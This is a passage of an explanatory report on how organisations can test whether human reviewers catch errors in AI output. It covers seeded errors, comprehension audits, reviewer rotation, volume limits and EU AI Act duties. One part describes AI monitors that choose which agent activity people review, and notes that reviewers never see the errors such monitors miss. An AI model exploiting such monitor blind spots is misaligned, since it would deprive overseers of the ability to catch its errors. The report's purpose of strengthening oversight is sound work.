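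Doubling the number of planted threats to 186 per officer would raise the reliability of the scores to 0.82, while 50 would give only 0.56. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. In the last six months, when most officers were catching nearly everything, reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 planted threats per officer. So an organisation should be cautious about judging an individual on 50 planted items.

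Seeded errors give a catch rate but not a false alarm rate. To measure discrimination, the organisation also has to include outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. If the reviewer in the example rejected 5 of 50 such outputs, d′ would be about 1.5.

The time required is modest. A reviewer needs five hours to check 50 seeds at six minutes each, and someone has to prepare them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for a good score. Reviewers might learn to recognise the style of the seeds without getting better at finding real errors.

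### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch many seeded errors without understanding the work as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test that understanding at companies that develop AI, where agents now write much of the code. Nobody has yet tried these audits.

An independent auditor chooses and studies a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting, so they have little time to cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers.

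The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that produced it, and be familiar with the results. Auditors don't expect anyone to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. No single person has to understand everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect.

| Grade | What the auditors find | What happens next |
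|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect examined | The auditors may make optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area | The team must close it by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a serious gap in something important, or poor understanding in general | The company pauses release of anything that depends on the work until the team closes the gap |

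Auditors would grade people on what they understood when they approved the work, not on what they have learned since. A unit that repeatedly failed these audits would lose its authority to release any work. Individuals would face no discipline, because the threat of punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

If auditors choose work at random, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of all work that would fail. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, because one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to more than a quarter.

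An audit could show that a team can't explain what an agent's code does and accepted it because the tests passed. It wouldn't show how many errors the team catches, because people who understand a program well can still overlook a wrong number in it.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make staff check more carefully, and they cite research by Mosier and colleagues on pilots who felt accountable. That support is weak, because merely telling the pilots they were accountable had no clear effect.

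Audits would be expensive because the auditors need as much expertise as the staff they question, and months of access to the company's code and plans. Bodkin and colleagues therefore designed the audits for the leading AI companies, and acknowledge that the audits may be hard to extend to smaller ones. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access.

### Managing the work of review

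Other measures change who reviews, how much they review and what they do the rest of the time.

| Measure | Where it stands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating reviewers | Borrowed from airports | New reviewers know less about the work |
| Checking long runs of approvals | Proposed | Second reviews, and staff who feel watched |
| Limiting volume | Proposed, with support from research on attention | More reviewers or slower work |
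| Closer review where harm is greatest | In use at AI companies, effect on missed errors unknown | Less attention to work that only looks safe |
| Scheduled work without AI | Proposed for factories in 1983, untested for AI review | Slower work, and possibly worse results |
| Automated tests before human review | Standard in software, effect on human review uncertain | Writing and updating the tests |

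At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, cites a study in which officers' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Yu and colleagues propose a slower rotation for code review to limit habituation, so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' pull requests. But ten people who share 1,000 reviews will average 100 each under any rota, so rotation reduces exposure only if more people join or reviewers spend part of their time on other work.

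Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection when someone has approved many pull requests in a row. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and says that if a system makes errors and its operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. Whether that is true depends on how many outputs the operator has seen and how often the system is wrong. If 1% of outputs are wrong, there is a 61% chance that a run of 50 contains no errors, but if 10% are wrong, the chance is about 0.5%. A long run of approvals is therefore a good reason to recheck a sample of them, but not proof of carelessness. Reviewers could also avoid the check by rejecting something trivial now and then.

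To limit volume, an organisation first has to know how long a proper review takes. If it takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has five hours a day for it, that person can review 25 outputs a day. If 100 arrive each day, the organisation needs four reviewers; with only one, it must decide which 75 outputs will go unreviewed. Mitchell and colleagues say employers should also drop targets that reward the amount of output, since these give reviewers a reason to hurry.

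Companies will feel pressure to raise any such limit. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

The choice of AI system also affects how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss.

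When there is too much to read, people can concentrate on the outputs that could do the most harm. AI companies already use other AI systems to choose which outputs people review. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. With this approach, reviewers never see the errors that the monitor misses. An organisation can test for such misses by planting errors before the monitor runs and by having people read a random sample of unflagged work.

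Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second human reviewer for the most consequential actions. A second crew member did not reduce errors in the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, so it is probably safer for the two reviewers to judge separately before comparing answers.

An organisation can schedule work without AI to try to preserve the skills that reviewers need. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and nobody knows how much practice would be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests periodically testing how many planted faults reviewers catch without help, to measure the result.

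Half a day a week without AI takes up a tenth of working time. Doctors working without it could also miss something in a real patient that the AI would have found. They could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would also give them feedback. Managers would have to make sure that people work unaided, which Shen and Tamkin found hard to enforce.

Automated tests can settle questions that need no judgement, such as whether an invoice adds up or a cited article exists. This gives reviewers more time to ask whether the customer was entitled to a refund, or whether the article supports the claim. But reviewers may find a passed test too reassuring and overlook defects it can't detect. Any errors seeded to check reviewers should therefore be ones the tests can't detect, or the tests will catch them before a person sees them.

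### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers training, and Article 14 covers human oversight. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened Article 4 and postponed Article 14. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to organisations that develop AI systems or use them at work. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, taking into account what those people already know. AI Campus (2026), a German learning platform, explains in *EU AI Act* that employers don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence. One reason given in the amendment for the change is the burden that the stricter duty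 placed on smaller companies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

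These oversight duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties for standalone systems did not change.

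Awareness of automation bias is a low standard, since teaching people about it did not reduce omission errors in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer could provide all the required controls without knowing how often people use them correctly.

### Does an attendance record show that review works?

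Attendance records may help an employer show that it took measures under Article 4, but they don't show whether anyone catches more errors. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits would all have counted as trained, even though they mainly rejected more of its correct answers.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially supervises an AI system but cannot in practice judge it independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure. A training certificate is weak evidence of expertise and no evidence of the other four. A well-trained reviewer who has 100 outputs to read and time for only 25 will still miss errors.

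According to Buser and colleagues, EU airport security rules require extra training for officers whose catch rate on planted threats falls below a set level. The AI Act has no equivalent for people who review AI output.

Attendance records are more useful when an organisation combines them with seeded errors. An employer that can't train everyone at once could choose at random who takes the course first, then compare the two groups before the rest take it. With 20 reviewers in each group and 50 seeded errors per reviewer, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 8 points, assuming that reviewers' own catch rates typically differ from the average by about 10 points. If the trained group caught 70% of the seeded errors and the other group 60%, the employer would have reasonable evidence that the course raised the catch rate. It would still need to check that the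 trained reviewers weren't also rejecting more good work.
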